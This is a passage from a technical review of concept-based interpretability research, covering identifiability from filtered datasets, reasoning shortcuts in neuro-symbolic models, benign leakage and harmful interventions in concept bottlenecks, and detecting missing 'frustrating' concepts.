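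### Choosing a translation

Barbiero and colleagues describe the problem as one of translation. A translation maps the words of one vocabulary to words of another. It is sound on a set of objects if every object in the set that satisfies a word also satisfies its translation. In their example, translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" ("one") is not.

Whether a translation is sound depends on which objects are in the set. If the set contains only red sports cars and blue vans, a model's word for red paint and its word for a sports body are both sound translations of "red". Adding a red van rules out the word for a sports body. Aligning a model therefore means choosing among the translations that are sound on the training data, and the choice matters for objects outside that data.

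According to Barbiero and colleagues, developers usually make this choice by matching the model's concepts as closely as possible to a reference set, as Koh and colleagues did with annotations. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which less supervision is enough.

### Concepts as directions

In 2024, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, proposed a geometric definition of a concept. Each input X corresponds to a point Z in a representation space, with X = f(Z). The function f can be very complicated, but it must be differentiable and never send two points to the same input. A simple concept is a direction a in this space, and its value for an input is the dot product

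s = a · Z

For example, if "red" is the direction (1, 2), images at (1, 1) and (3, 0) both have a redness of 3. All images with that redness lie on one straight line, or on a flat surface if the space has more dimensions. "Small dark red object" combines two directions, one for size and one for redness. The individual coordinates of Z don't have to mean anything.

The method needs one unfiltered dataset and several filtered ones. To make a "dark red" dataset, someone goes through a collection of images and keeps those that look dark red. People's judgements are noisy, so the chance of keeping an image falls gradually as its redness s moves away from the target value b. If p(Z) is the density of the original collection, the density of the filtered one is proportional to

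p(Z) × exp(−(b − s)² / 2σ²)

where σ measures the noise. With σ = 1, an image one unit from the target is 61% as likely to be kept as an image exactly on target, and an image three units away about 1% as likely.

Filtering conditions on a property without anyone having to change it, so the method can be used for properties that people can recognise but not set, such as psychological traits. But Rajendran and colleagues give up the causal interpretation by using conditioning. Their definition doesn't cover what else would change if someone made an object redder.

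### Why a few filtered datasets can be enough

Suppose we train a classifier to distinguish a filtered dataset from the unfiltered one. With σ = 1, the log-odds of the best possible classifier are

−s²/2 + bs + a constant

This equals −(s − b)²/2 plus another constant, so we can learn only how far an image is from the target from a single filtered dataset. An image one unit redder than the target gives the same result as an image one unit less red.

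A second filtered dataset with a different target resolves this. If the targets are 0 and 2, the log-odds are −s²/2 and −s²/2 + 2s, each plus a constant. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 2s plus a constant, which is redness up to scale and shift, however complicated f is. Identifying one concept therefore takes three datasets, one unfiltered and two filtered.

Rajendran and colleagues' theorem extends this to n concepts, for which n + 2 datasets are typically enough. Besides the conditions on f and the bell-shaped noise in the filtering, it has three requirements:

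- The directions are linearly independent, so no concept is a weighted sum of the others.
- The filters are varied enough. Let M be a table with one row per filtered dataset and one column per concept, containing 1/σ² where the dataset filters on the concept and 0 elsewhere. Let B be the same table with each entry multiplied by the target value. M must have rank n, and some weighted sum of the rows must cancel every column of M but no column of B. In the example, the weights 1 and −1 turn the column (1, 1) of M into 0 and the column (0, 2) of B into −2.
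- For any two concepts, some dataset filters on the first but not the second. If someone only ever selects objects that are both red and large, nothing separates "red" from "large".

Under these conditions, any two models of this kind that reproduce all the datasets agree on the concept values, up to order, scale and shift. The number of datasets needed doesn't depend on the size of the representation. Seven datasets are typically enough to learn five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Rajendran and colleagues contrast this with causal representation learning, which tries to recover every generative factor and would need about 1,000 datasets from interventions.

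The theorem is about distributions, so it doesn't give the number of images each dataset should contain. It also assumes that the unfiltered images have a probability density over the whole representation space, which means no two concepts can match perfectly. The collections of red sports cars and blue vans break this assumption.

### Tests of the geometric definition

To test the theorem, Rajendran and colleagues generated data with two to four concepts in spaces of three to eight dimensions. They trained a network to distinguish filtered from unfiltered samples, giving its last layer the same form as the log-odds above. In their main results, R², which measures how well linear functions of the learned values fit the true ones, ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, and the average correlation between matched pairs of learned and true concepts ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. The lower correlations suggest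 that some concepts remained slightly mixed, which would not lower R² because a linear function can separate them.

They also examined two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. A caption such as "a red flower" works somewhat like a filter, although CLIP's training doesn't exactly fit the theorem. The researchers used labelled pictures of simple 3D scenes to find a direction for each property, then computed the concept values of new pictures:

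| Shape | Average value, first model | Average value, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Cylinder | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Ball | −3.6 | −1.2 |
| Ellipsoid | −11.8 | −5.5 |

The two columns are roughly linearly related, as the theorem would predict for two models that had learned the same concept. Colours fitted the pattern less well, which Rajendran and colleagues attribute to colour needing at least two numbers to describe it. The experiment supports the idea that concepts are directions, but it doesn't test whether filtered data would reveal those directions, because the researchers used labels to find them.

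The direction for the angle of the scene shows that a concept's name can be misleading. In the first model, its average value was −4.9 at −30 degrees, 8.2 at 0 degrees and −6.6 at 30 degrees. The researchers note that it corresponds to the absolute size of the angle. Someone who read it as "orientation" couldn't tell a left turn from a right turn, and the direction fails the monotonicity condition D2.

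The preprint *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail an experiment on truthfulness in language models. An existing technique averages the difference between a model's activations for true and false answers to the same questions, then adds this average to the model's activations as it runs. If the questions are diverse, differences unrelated to truth should cancel out, leaving the direction for truth. The researchers modified the technique by giving more weight to questions similar to the one being asked. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, a version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters scored 25.7% unmodified, 28.8% with the existing technique and 29.5% with theirs. Their version also changed the model's outputs more.

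The researchers call this a proof of concept. They assumed that the model represents truth as a direction, and a gain of 0.7 percentage points is weak evidence that they found this direction. Like any concept correction, the technique also does not establish whether "truthful" is the right name for the direction.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

Filtering by concept still requires someone to recognise the concept. Labels for the final task are often cheaper, and a designer may also know the rule that connects the concepts to the label. Neuro-symbolic models build this rule into the label predictor and learn the concepts from labels alone. These models can predict every label correctly while using concepts with the wrong meaning, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

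In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe a driving system that must stop for pedestrians and at red lights. The system may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, because the car stops in both cases. This mistake becomes dangerous if an emergency vehicle reuses the concepts, because it is allowed to cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. Marra and colleagues also imagine training a model on three images of digits with only the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. The model can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

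We can count every solution in a smaller task. Two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the label is the XOR of the digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If the same encoder reads each image separately, it has four possible behaviours: output the digit, output its opposite, always output 0 or always output 1. Always giving the same output loses the information needed for the label. Either of the other two behaviours is enough to predict every label, because flipping both digits doesn't change whether they differ.

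With a separate encoder for each image, there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. If the label predictor is fixed to XOR, either both encoders must flip their digit or neither may. A learned predictor can also cope with one flip by learning the opposite rule, so four pairs succeed. Many more solutions appear when a single encoder reads both images together and can mix them:

| Encoder | Label predictor | Encoders that allow perfect labels | Of these, only reorder or flip the digits |
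|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, one image at a time | XOR | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| Separate for each image | XOR | 2 of 16 | 2 |
| Separate for each image | learned | 4 of 16 | 4 |
| Reads both images together | XOR | 16 of 256 | 4 |
| Reads both images together | learned | 84 of 256 | 8 |

One of the 84 computes the label, stores it in the first concept and sets the second to 0. A user shown concepts named "first digit" and "second digit" would get perfectly accurate "same" and "different" labels, but the explanations for both would be meaningless.

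### When labels are enough

In 2025, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extended the theory of reasoning shortcuts to models that learn the label predictor as well. They treat the generative factors g as the intended concepts. Let α be the function from these factors to the machine concepts, let β be the learned label predictor, and let β* be the correct rule. A model has the intended semantics if

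α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

P reorders the concepts, and ψ recodes the values of each concept separately and reversibly. The second equation requires the label predictor to undo both changes before it applies the correct rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training labels as well as possible without having the intended semantics.

This definition allows a concept's values to be flipped. In the XOR task, ψ can swap 0 and 1 in either concept or both, so all four successful pairs of separate encoders have the intended semantics. The researchers' formula for a fixed label predictor, however, subtracts only the unchanged encoder from the number of successful ones, so it counts the double flip as a shortcut even though the definition allows it.

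Their theorem states that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, meaning none in which α and β always give the same output for the same input, then every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics. It makes three assumptions:

- The input determines the factors without ambiguity.
- The factors determine the label.
- If two combinations of concept values lead to different labels, a mixture of the two never makes the label predictor as confident as the better of them does.

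The last assumption prevents a model from gaining by hedging between two concept values. Bortolotti and colleagues show that many common architectures satisfy it.

With two or more concepts, shortcuts always exist if a single encoder reads the whole input and the label predictor can be any function. The encoder could shuffle the combinations of concept values in any way, and the predictor could unshuffle them. In the XOR task, only eight of the 24 ways to shuffle the four combinations simply reorder or flip the digits. Ruling out shortcuts therefore requires another restriction on the model, such as making it read each image separately.

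A model that reads each image separately may still not learn the intended concepts. Suppose the images show digits from 0 to 9 and are labeled by whether the digits' sum is odd. A model can replace each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1 and still predict every label correctly. If the label is the sum itself, this replacement fails because 3 + 4 and 5 + 4 have different sums, so the model must distinguish 3 from 5.

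Whether the odd-or-even solution is a mistake depends on which concepts the designer intended. If they were "odd" and "even", the model has learned exactly those. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that several vocabularies can be valid for one task, and that coarser concepts may leave fewer shortcuts. The theorem takes the vocabulary as given.

### What models learn in practice

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models without concept annotations. They matched the learned concepts with the true ones before scoring them, so a high score means that someone who knew the matching could decode the learned concepts. They scored the label predictor on the true concepts, recoded to match the learned ones. The table shows the results for an ordinary concept bottleneck model as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

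| Task | Labels | Concepts | Label predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Class of a scene with 2 to 4 objects | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Action of a car in real traffic | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The first task has no shortcuts when the model reads the digits separately, and the model learned it almost perfectly. On the second and third tasks, the model predicted the labels well but learned the concepts poorly. The driving result is harder to interpret, because the model didn't predict the labels very well either.

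A neuro-symbolic model with the correct rule for odd sums built in still scored only 0.43 on concepts, despite scoring 0.99 on labels. The models also tended to merge several true concepts into one, which the researchers interpret as a bias toward simple solutions.

Another experiment used a biased version of the odd-sum task. The training set contained every pattern except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data by converting odd digits to 1 and even digits to 0, then subtracting the second from the first. This gives 0 for two odd or two even digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. For the missing pattern, it gives −1, which isn't a valid label.

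| Help during training | Labels on familiar patterns | Labels on the missing pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True concepts paired with labels, to teach the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Annotations for all concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept annotations teach the encoder which digit is which, but the label predictor can still learn the wrong rule from biased data. Teaching the rule has no effect if the encoder doesn't supply the digits the rule requires. Even with both methods, the label predictor scored only 0.69 on the true concepts for the missing pattern, and the score varied widely between runs.

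The remedies tested in this work came from rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues had released a year earlier in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). It offers customisable tasks with shortcuts, common measures of concept quality, and a formal procedure for checking whether a task has shortcuts. This check is useful before training because, if a task allows shortcuts, a high label score can't show that a model has avoided them. In their own tests with rsbench, the researchers found that both purely neural and neuro-symbolic models were far from learning good concepts reliably.

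### Comparing the remedies

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In the XOR task with a shared encoder, annotating a single image as "1" is enough to rule out the flip. On the odd-sum task, Bortolotti and colleagues found that more concept labels improved every score. But even complete labels fix only the encoder. If two concepts are strongly correlated in the training data, the label predictor can still use one in place of the other.

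Reconstruction requires the model to redraw the image from its concepts. A model that has reduced 3 and 5 to "odd" lacks the information to draw the right one, so in theory reconstruction prevents merging, provided that the concepts don't also store details of the handwriting. It doesn't prevent a flip, because a decoder can learn to draw a 0 whenever the concept is 1. In the experiments, adding reconstruction to concept labels improved neither the concepts nor the label predictor. Spreading the model's predictions more evenly over the possible concept values, a way to discourage merging that needs less computation, didn't help either.

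Training on several tasks at once restricts the concepts more tightly, because they have to work for all the tasks. Suppose we add to the XOR task a second label that is 1 only if both digits are 1. If both rules are fixed, the flip fails, since it turns two 1s into two 0s and gives the wrong second label. But if the model also learns the second rule, it can learn "1 only if both concepts are 0", and the flipped concepts still give the right labels. Bortolotti and colleagues cite a theorem about fixed rules in favour of this remedy. They add that it can be hard to find enough different tasks that use the same concepts.

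Contrastive training teaches a model to give similar concepts to altered copies of the same image and different concepts to different images. It was the only unsupervised remedy with a clear benefit, consistently reducing merging, but it did not improve the concept or label-predictor scores. A model can keep all ten digits apart and still give them values that are inconsistent with the intended rule.

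Reading each digit separately, which the researchers did in all their experiments, changes the model's structure instead of its training objective. This can help considerably, reducing the number of successful encoders in the XOR table from 84 to four. The method requires an input that divides into parts, one for each concept or group of concepts. Two digits on separate images meet this condition, but the redness and body type of a car do not.

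### Which changes are harmless to a reader

Both theorems leave some changes undetermined, but not the same ones:

| Change to the machine concepts | Filtered datasets | Task labels | Harmless to a reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different order | allowed | allowed | yes, once each concept has a name |
| Different unit or zero point | allowed | allowed | usually, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Reversed scale | allowed | allowed | no, unless the name is reversed too |
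| Scrambled values | excluded | allowed | no, if the values have an order |
| Two concepts blended | excluded | excluded | no |

Under both theorems, a concept's scale can be reversed, which can mislead a reader just as the reversed "bone spur" concept did. With filtered datasets, the person who made them can easily correct this. For example, if they filtered one of two datasets for deeper red, they can check whether that dataset has the higher average value.

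Scrambling is a bigger problem for task labels. A model that adds two digits could represent each digit d as 9 − d and compute the sum by subtracting both concept values from 18. It could also use an arbitrary code, such as 4 for a 7 and 0 for a 3, and learn the answer for every pair of codes. Each version has the intended semantics, because the label predictor undoes the code. But the user sees the code and has to decode it without help. Monotonicity would exclude the arbitrary code but accept 9 − d.

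Identifying a concept therefore leaves much less annotation to do, but still some. For a yes-or-no concept, one reliable labelled example is enough to settle which value means yes. An arbitrary code for the ten digits requires labelled examples of at least nine of them. The matching method of Fokkema and colleagues uses labels in this way for continuous concepts that an identifiability method has already recovered.

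The theorems also differ in whose concept they recover. Those that use filtered datasets recover the concept as the person who filtered the data understands it. If that person counts orange as red, the recovered concept of red will include orange, and it will be precisely identified even if the reader draws the boundary elsewhere. Theorems that use task labels, which don't record judgements about individual concepts, recover the factors the designer chose to describe the task. The reader may not use those factors at all.

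## Incomplete human vocabularies: useful leakage and concept frustration

The definitions discussed so far take the list of human concepts as given, but the list may be too short for the task. If an animal classifier has concepts for fur and stripes but none for scales, it will often fail to recognise reptiles, however well its existing concepts are aligned. A designer can accept the errors, let the model carry the missing information in unnamed variables, or find the missing concept and add it to the list.

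### Measuring what the list leaves out

Espinosa Zarlenga defines completeness using the information that an input X provides about the label Y to someone who already knows the values of all the concepts C. The concept set is complete if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Suppose the label is one of four equally common combinations of two shapes and two colours, and the only concept is "shape". The image also shows the colour, which provides 1 more bit of information about the label. A model that predicts the label only from a perfect, leak-free "shape" variable has to guess the colour, so it gets half the labels right.

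Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real concept sets are incomplete, because annotation is expensive and designers can't foresee every concept a future task will need. Concepts proposed by a language model don't solve the problem, since bottlenecks built from them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. He assumes users will not accept a large loss of accuracy, and concludes that the label predictor needs some leaked information.

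Espinosa Zarlenga sorts the usual objections to leakage into three groups. The first is that leakage makes concept corrections unreliable. With the blend shape + 0.2 × colour, for example, a user who sets the value to 1 to correct the shape also sets the colour to 0. He replies that several leaky models respond to corrections at least as well as leak-free ones. In a concept embedding model, for instance, a correction swaps one vector for another, and both can carry the extra information. But he also found leaky models that hardly respond to corrections when the concept set is incomplete.

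Other critics say that leakage makes a model uninterpretable. He considers this claim unfalsifiable unless they first define interpretability. The last objections concern safety, including the risk that a model will rely on spurious correlations. He accepts these as legitimate but regards them as general problems of deep learning, and does not try to rebut them.

### Benign leakage

His definition of benign leakage divides the representation of each concept into two parts. A correction overwrites the aligned part, C̄ᵢ, and leaves the residual, Rᵢ, unchanged. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

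- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the residuals contain all the information about the label that the true concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The aligned part adds as much information about the label to the rest of the model's representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. (Ĉ₋ᵢ and C₋ᵢ stand for all the other concepts, as represented and as annotated.)

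In the example with four labels, a model meets both conditions if it stores the shape in the aligned part and the colour in the residual. If the residual also contains a copy of the shape, sufficiency still holds but localisation fails, because the aligned part now adds 0 bits instead of 1. The label predictor could then take the shape from the residual, in which case correcting the aligned part would not change the predicted label.

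To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the label loss after every named concept has its true value:

L_int = E[loss(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

With a sufficiently flexible label predictor, the lowest possible value of this loss is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts and the residuals are known:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

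The model can't change the first term on the right, so reducing the loss increases the second term, which is the quantity in the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that corrections are already localised. Espinosa Zarlenga has no proof that training produces localisation, but suggests it does because networks tend to learn simple solutions. Reading a concept from the place where the correction puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

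### Accuracy with 22 bird concepts

The main experiment used 7 of the 28 groups of attributes in CUB, which left 22 concepts. A hybrid model passed these concepts to a linear label predictor, along with 500 unnamed variables that it could use freely. Trained with L_int, the hybrid model identified 73.3% of the birds. An independently trained bottleneck, which had little opportunity to use leaked information, identified 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%.

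The hybrid also had a larger area under the curve of label accuracy against the share of concepts corrected, though this partly reflects its higher starting point. Without L_int, a hybrid of this size hardly responded to corrections. L_int even affected an ordinary network trained without any concept loss. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 of the network's neurons with the true concept values. Afterwards, the neurons' own outputs predicted those concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

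To find out whether the hybrid used concepts in the same way as the leak-free model, he compared the five largest weights that each model gave to a species. On average, 4.31 of the five belonged to the same concepts, compared with 4.45 for two leak-free models trained from different random seeds and 2.01 for a hybrid trained without L_int. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many small weights can together outweigh five large ones. If five named concepts each contribute 2 to a species' score and 500 unnamed variables each contribute 0.1, the concepts contribute 10 in total and the unnamed variables 50, yet the five largest weights could all belong to named concepts.

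On a set of animal photographs with only 9 of the original 85 concepts, L_int raised the initial accuracy of some ordinary joint bottlenecks above that of the independent one. Their accuracy then fell with simulated user corrections, because each correction erased leaked information.

### What the reader loses

Critics of leakage object that a reader who sees only the named concepts can't reconstruct how the model reached its prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete concept set can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. But a leak-free bottleneck computes its prediction from the named concepts alone, so a reader who knows the label predictor can repeat the calculation exactly. The concepts can't explain why the true label sometimes differs from the prediction.

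With the hybrid, two birds can have the same 22 concept values but receive different species labels. No one could derive both labels from those values, so the model fails Barbiero and colleagues' test of consistent reasoning. The 22 named variables might each satisfy condition D1, but Marconato and colleagues' framework requires names for every variable the label predictor receives, including the 500 unnamed ones. If the extra information is inside a named variable instead, that variable fails D1. D1 therefore makes the claim about interpretability testable.

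Espinosa Zarlenga's stronger argument is that partial explanations are still useful. Experts often give partial reasons too, and he sees no reason to choose a less accurate model whose explanations use the same short list of concepts. This is persuasive if the user mainly wants the right label. A user who wants to check the reasons for the label gets less from the hybrid, because the deciding reason may not be one of the named concepts.

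He also acknowledges, citing a 2025 study he led, that leakage may severely weaken corrections when the inputs change. Suppose a hospital buys a new x-ray machine that alters the unnamed variables. A radiologist can correct every named rating, but the label predictor will still receive unnamed values unlike any in its training data. The radiologist can't correct those because nobody knows what they should be.

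### Corrections that make the prediction worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, examine whether benign leakage makes corrections safe. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as the resulting change in the average label loss:

harm(S) = loss after correcting S − loss before any correction

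They prove that this can be positive even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. In their construction, a known concept C and a hidden factor U are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is C + bU, with b = 3 for example. The model predicts C wrongly in a small share p of cases. Its residual is 0 if its predicted concept equals U and 1 otherwise. The label predictor can therefore recover U by comparing the residual with the predicted concept.

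Suppose C = 1 and U = 0, so the label is 1, but the model predicts C = 0. The residual is 0 because the predicted concept equals U. The label predictor correctly infers that U is 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. A user then corrects the concept to 1. The residual is still 0, so the label predictor infers that U equals the corrected concept and outputs 1 + 3 = 4, which increases the error from 1 to 3.

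If the model mispredicts the concept in 1% of cases, the residual falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits, yet every correction of a real mistake makes the prediction worse. Verghese and colleagues describe the possible harm as arbitrarily large, but this is because b, and with it the scale of the label, has no upper limit. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that benign leakage alone can't guarantee useful corrections, since their usefulness also depends on the label predictor. In this example, L_int would favour a residual equal to U, which would make corrections harmless.

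L_int is also limited to the case in which someone has corrected every concept, whereas real users usually correct only a few. Suppose the severity of arthritis is the number of signs present out of two, bone spurs and joint narrowing. A knee has a bone spur but no narrowing, and the model reports the reverse. It still predicts the correct severity of 1 because the two errors cancel. If the radiologist adds the bone spur, the prediction rises to 2, and it returns to 1 only when she also removes the narrowing. The concept set is complete here and nothing leaks, so a harmful partial correction doesn't always mean the label predictor is faulty.

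Verghese and colleagues add a second training term, L_mono, which penalises any increase in the label loss when one more concept is corrected. They sample sets of corrected concepts at random during training. L_mono can change the residual and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, so the model can't reduce the penalty by predicting concepts less accurately.

They trained hybrid models on CUB with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and tested 512 random orders of correction. Without L_int or L_mono, correcting all the concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it decreased the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a state with a higher loss than before any correction. Adding L_mono reduced this share to 51.4%, and the average worst increase along the way from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

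The 91.2% includes very small increases, and the random orders may produce combinations of concepts that no real user would. But harm is an average over images, so a correction that is safe by this definition can still worsen the prediction for a particular patient. Harm was generally greater when the concept set left out more information about the label.

### Letting a correction change the residual

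In the two-factor example, the correction did damage because the residual stayed the same. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a model that updates the residual too. For each image, it predicts a joint bell-shaped distribution over the concept scores and the residual scores, including how they vary together. After a correction, it replaces the average residual μ_r with

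μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (corrected concept scores − μ_c)

where μ_c contains the predicted concept scores, Σ_rc the covariances between residuals and concepts, and Σ_cc the covariances among the concepts. Suppose a concept has a predicted score of −1, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with a residual whose average is 0. If a user corrects the score to 2, an increase of 3, the average residual rises to 1.5.

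Conditioning on a correction treats it as information about the image, which is usually what the user intends. For example, if a user corrects the colour of the iron bar to red, conditioning can raise the estimated temperature, whereas De Felice and colleagues' causal bottleneck would leave it unchanged. In the two-factor example, a covariance that varied with the image could flip the residual along with the concept and so give the right label.

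Marcou and colleagues tested the model on CUB and on AwA2, which has photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table shows label accuracy before any correction.

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Leak-free bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
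| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On AwA2, the leaky models did better than the classifier given the true concepts, which suggests that they used information those nine concepts lack. On CUB, the classifier given the true concepts was more accurate than any leaky model, so the leak-free model's low accuracy (47.9%) is mostly due to errors in predicting the concepts. With all 112 concepts, many of which overlap, a model can compensate for an error in one by using others, but with 22 it has fewer to use. The same probably applies to Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison of 47.6% with 73.3%, because he shortened the CUB list by the same procedure. These CUB results are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of missing concepts than they seem.

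The residual still added something on CUB, since correcting all 22 concepts brought the new model above 90%. With 500 residual variables, corrections barely changed the model's accuracy when it was trained without L_int, but had a strong effect when it was trained with L_int. The main experiments did not include a version trained with L_int that kept the residual fixed, so they don't show how much the updating itself helped. Marcou and colleagues also note that a concept and a residual can be related across images without having much covariance within any one image, in which case a correction hardly changes the residual.

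### A missing concept that changes how the others relate

Leakage lets a model work around a gap in the vocabulary. Another approach is to look for signs of the gap and then fill it. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for hidden concepts that conflict with what people expect of the known ones.

Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects that moving closer to one pole means moving farther from the other. This is also true on the surface of a round Earth. But when a diver descends, both distances shrink if they are measured along the smaller sphere at that depth. With a radius of 1, a point on the equator is about 1.57 from each pole at the surface and 0.79 halfway to the centre. Depth is the missing concept, and it connects the two distances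 in a way the traveller can't account for.

Parisini and colleagues call such a concept frustrating. The term comes from the physics of magnets, where three atoms are frustrated if no arrangement minimizes the energy of all three pairs at once. A frustrating concept conflicts with someone's expectations but is not a logical contradiction, because three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another. This happens, for example, if they have equal variances and always add up to the same total.

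### Similarity weighted by the task

To detect frustration, Parisini and colleagues train three models on the activations of a pretrained network. A concept bottleneck model supplies a direction q for each known concept, and a sparse autoencoder supplies a direction d for each unsupervised feature. The third model is a small black-box classifier that predicts the label.

The Euclidean similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, regardless of whether either affects the label. The researchers instead use the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the classifier's predicted probabilities are to small changes in the activations a. If p is the predicted probability of the label and g is the gradient of its logit, the matrix is

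F(a) = p(1 − p) g gᵀ

They average it over the training examples for which p is between 0.2 and 0.8. With F̄ for this average, the similarity of q and d is

S = qᵀF̄d / √(qᵀF̄q × dᵀF̄d)

The numerator is the average of p(1 − p)(g · q)(g · d). The dot products measure how fast the logit changes along q and d, as in TCAV. Two directions are therefore similar if small steps along them tend to move the prediction the same way for the same examples.

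Let Z be the similarity of two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an unsupervised direction. The triplet of two concepts and a direction is frustrated if Z and the product S₁S₂ have opposite signs. The score for a pair of known concepts is the largest |S₁S₂| among the directions that frustrate it, or zero if there are none. The global score is the average over all pairs.

If Z = −0.6, S₁ = 0.7 and S₂ = 0.5, then S₁S₂ = 0.35. This product is positive while Z is negative, so the triplet is frustrated and scores 0.35.

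These numbers illustrate the rule, but no three directions could produce them. Similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 correspond to angles of about 46 and 60 degrees, so the two known concepts can be at most 106 degrees apart, and Z cannot be lower than about −0.27. With Z = −0.2 the triplet is possible and still scores 0.35, because the rule uses only the sign of Z. Two almost unrelated known concepts can therefore get a high score if a small error gives Z the wrong sign. The same geometry keeps the score of any pair below 0.5, although Parisini and colleagues give the range of the global score as 0 to 1.

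### Why one example is not enough

The matrix for a single example has rank one, meaning that it registers movement along only one direction, g. The similarity then reduces to

S = (g · q)(g · d) / (|g · q| |g · d|)

This is 1 if both directions move the logit the same way and −1 if they move it in opposite ways. Write s₁, s₂ and t for the signs of g · q₁, g · q₂ and g · d. Then S₁ = s₁t and S₂ = s₂t, and

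S₁S₂ = s₁s₂t² = s₁s₂ = Z

The two signs always agree, so a single example can never register frustration.

Averaging helps only if the gradient changes direction across examples. Suppose half the examples have the gradient (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), with equal weights. The similarity is then the ordinary cosine. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart have pairwise similarities of −0.5, so if two of them are known concepts, the third gives a frustration score of 0.25. But if all the gradients lay along the same line, F̄ would still have rank one and every score would be zero.

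### Simulations

Parisini and colleagues first simulated the flat and round worlds. The label was whether a buried treasure lay within 0.75 of a fixed point, and the known concepts were the two distances. In 50 simulations of each world, the global score was significantly higher for the round world (p = 0.0054). The Euclidean version of the score did not differ significantly between the two worlds (p = 0.118).

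However, the simulated data do not quite match the structure described in the example. At any fixed depth, one distance rises as the other falls, but the researchers drew depths evenly from the surface to the centre, and deep points are close to both poles. The average product of the distances is then 2/3, and the product of their averages is (π/4)², or about 0.62, so their covariance is slightly positive. Both distances have a negative covariance with depth, so the three covariances satisfy the sign rule and are not frustrated. The score uses learned directions instead of covariances, and it is unclear what made it rise.

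A second set of simulations controlled the correlations directly, using 600 datasets with 50 concepts each. The datasets varied in how many concepts were known (10 to 40), how much the label depended on the hidden ones, and how the hidden concepts related to the known ones. The hidden concepts were independent of the known ones, reinforced the correlations among them, or opposed those correlations, which produces frustration. With the other settings matched, the bottleneck models predicted both the label and the known concepts less accurately under frustration (p < 0.0001 for both). The black-box classifier was about as accurate with frustrated relations as with reinforcing ones.

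For such data, Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy that a classifier can achieve from the true known concepts:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(signal / noise)

The signal is the variation in the label's underlying score that the known concepts can predict, and the noise is the rest. Frustration can change the signal in either direction. Suppose two known concepts each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. A hidden concept has a weight of 1 in the task, and its covariances with them are 0.3 and 0.3 (reinforcing) or 0.3 and −0.3 (frustrated). If the noise is 1, the formula gives:

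| Weights of the known concepts in the task | Reinforcing | Frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 86% | 84% |
| 1 and −1 | 76% | 82% |

The loss of accuracy in the simulations is thus an average result, which need not hold for a particular task.

The global score was also higher in the frustrated datasets, while the Euclidean version did not reliably detect them. But the labels in these data come from a weighted sum of normally distributed quantities, so the gradient of a perfect classifier would always lie along the same line. As shown above, every score would then be zero. The differences the researchers measured must therefore come from how the trained classifier departed from a perfect one.

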